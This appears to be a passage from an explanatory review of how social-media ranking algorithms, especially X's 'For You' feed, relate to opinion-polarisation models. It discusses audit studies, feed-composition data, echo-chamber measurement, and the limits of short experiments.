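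Replies may explain this. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that people mostly liked and reposted content, which brought them more of the same. Only 6.8% of their interactions were replies, but these often went to posts that clashed with their values. The algorithm seems to have given replies extra weight. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but that seems to apply only to replies. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute this difference to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to.

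The study was observational, didn't measure changes in opinion, and looked at clashes of values, which aren't the same as political disagreements. Still, it describes a feedback loop unlike the one in most models, because arguing with opponents brings a user more posts to argue with. This should make people more moderate under averaging but drive them apart under repulsion.

Gauthier and colleagues measured the feeds themselves by recording up to 100 posts from each of a participant's two feeds.

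| Measure | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative share of political posts, Democrats' feeds | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Conservative share of political posts, Republicans' and independents' feeds | 52.4% | 54.2% |

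The algorithm showed Democrats more posts from the other side than they would have seen from the accounts they followed. This contradicts models in which personalisation always reduces exposure to opponents. The feeds of Republicans and independents moved slightly the other way, but that group is too mixed to treat the liberal posts it saw as coming from opponents.

Audits like these can go out of date quickly. After the study by Epstein and colleagues appeared in August 2026, X's former head of product said the platform had recently changed how it predicts replies, giving friends' posts a 15-fold boost. By his account, this reduced enraging content about tenfold.

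### Separate communities and concentrated attention

Estimates of how separate people are depend heavily on what researchers count. Democrats in the X experiment followed mostly liberal accounts, so the cross-party share of their political posts (comparable to q) was about 0.05. Keijzer and Mäs cite other studies that found that most Twitter users encounter diverse content and that Facebook's algorithm separates people less than their own choices do.

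Whether contact is friendly or hostile also matters. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, argue that studies of echo chambers have reached contradictory results partly because they don't make this distinction. Suppose a community's members have 70 friendly interactions with one another and 30 interactions with the other side, of which 25 are insults. Counting all interactions gives q = 0.3, which looks fairly well mixed, but counting only the friendly ones gives 5 out of 75, or about 0.07. In the two-community reinforcement model with Ka = 3, opposed camps withstand a shared drift below q = 0.27, so the model would predict that these camps withstand it only if the insults are excluded.

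Even an accurate value of q leaves out much of a network's structure. Keijzer and Mäs simulated 120 agents on a ring, each with ten ties, using a bounded-confidence rule. They then moved some ties at random, which left fewer closed triangles. Networks with more triangles broke into more opinion groups at every level of personalisation, and the difference was greatest when personalisation was strongest. However, the experiment represented personalisation by a narrower confidence bound, so its results can't separate the effect of a feed that hides distant opinions from the effect of people ignoring them.

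Many simulations also have agents influence one neighbour at a time, whereas a post on a real platform can reach all followers at once. Keijzer and Mäs compared the two in a model of 100 agents who hold traits on five topics and copy traits more readily from similar neighbours. Broadcasting left more disagreement between neighbours. It makes an author's followers more alike all at once, and someone who had something in common with only a few of them can lose every remaining link. With one-to-one contact, other neighbours have time to pull those followers back. Models with only pairwise contact may therefore underestimate how easily online networks fragment.

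The evidence that attention is concentrated is better. In the table above, the average post in the algorithmic feed has 14 times as many likes as the median post, so a small number of posts get most of the likes. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that only 13.6% of participants on Bluesky ever engaged with toxic content, and that the most active 5% accounted for 75% of this engagement. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that platforms amplify a small group of extreme voices who dominate discussion.

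This does not show that those voices act like the polarising hubs in the simulations. People who often engage with toxic posts may have few followers, and popular accounts may post mostly about entertainment. A polarising hub must also keep its extreme opinion, and none of these studies measured how readily popular users change their opinions.

Political activists on X are probably the closest match to the simulated hubs. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm increased activists' share of the feed and promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly. In models where users average the opinions they see, both changes help opposed stubborn hubs divide a population. If all activists were stubborn, held opinions of +1 or −1 and had completely separate audiences, the earlier formula would give those audiences opinions of about ±0.22 with the chronological feed and ±0.27 with the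 algorithmic one. Even these figures are too extreme, because users see some activists from both sides and also hear from people outside X.

### What a short experiment leaves out

An experiment on individual users can miss most of the effect that the same change would have on a whole platform. Suppose a feed reduces the attention people give to the other community from q = 0.3 to q = 0.05. Under anchored averaging with a weight of 0.8 on others' opinions, if everyone's feed changes, the communities move from ±0.29s to ±0.71s, where s is the distance of their original opinions from neutral. If only one user's feed changes, that user's friends stay at 0.29s and the user moves only to 0.41s. The experiment would detect just over a quarter of the full effect, even if it ran until opinions settled.

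A seven-week study on X might also be too short to test the predictions, but it's hard to tell because a round in most simulations doesn't correspond to any particular number of days. Seven weeks could equal many rounds in one model and very few in another.

Ranking also changes what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranked feeds which messages are rewarded with reach, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile and each reaches twice as many people as an ordinary post. If users choose the style of their next post in proportion to each style's total reach, the hostile share rises to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. An experiment that changes only readers' feeds would not detect this, because the treatment and control groups still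 read posts by the same people. Most simulations also leave it out, since their agents post their own opinions regardless of what gets attention.

Clementson explains how short-term null results and long-term harm can coexist, but doesn't show that the harm occurs. Effects across a whole platform could also be smaller than those on individuals, or go in the opposite direction. In Chitra and Musco's simulation, for example, changes meant to reduce disagreement on a platform often increased it. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarisation more if a platform applied them to everyone, because less polarised users would share less polarising content and authors would adapt. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't show it.

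The limits of experiments are no reason to trust an untested model. If researchers count a positive result as support but blame a null result on the experiment being too short, no result could count against the model. A model that matches known data may also have the wrong mechanism. Baumann and co-authors used a model based on reinforcement to reproduce the two-peaked distribution of opinions in Twitter debates, but repulsion can produce two peaks as well. The problem is harder for simulations with language-model agents, because researchers can't inspect the rule by which the agents update their opinions.

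Better tests are possible. Thompson and colleagues judged update rules on data they had not used for fitting, and Keijzer and colleagues measured people's responses before simulating their consequences. Modellers could also publish predictions before a platform changes its algorithm for everyone, including the size and timing of the effect. The change to X's handling of replies in 2026 would have been a good opportunity, because models based on averaging and on repulsion make opposite predictions about what happens when people see fewer posts from opponents. Without a control group, it would still be hard to separate the effect from other events. A platform could largely avoid this problem by introducing the change in some randomly chosen communities first, which would also capture most of the influence that users have on one another.
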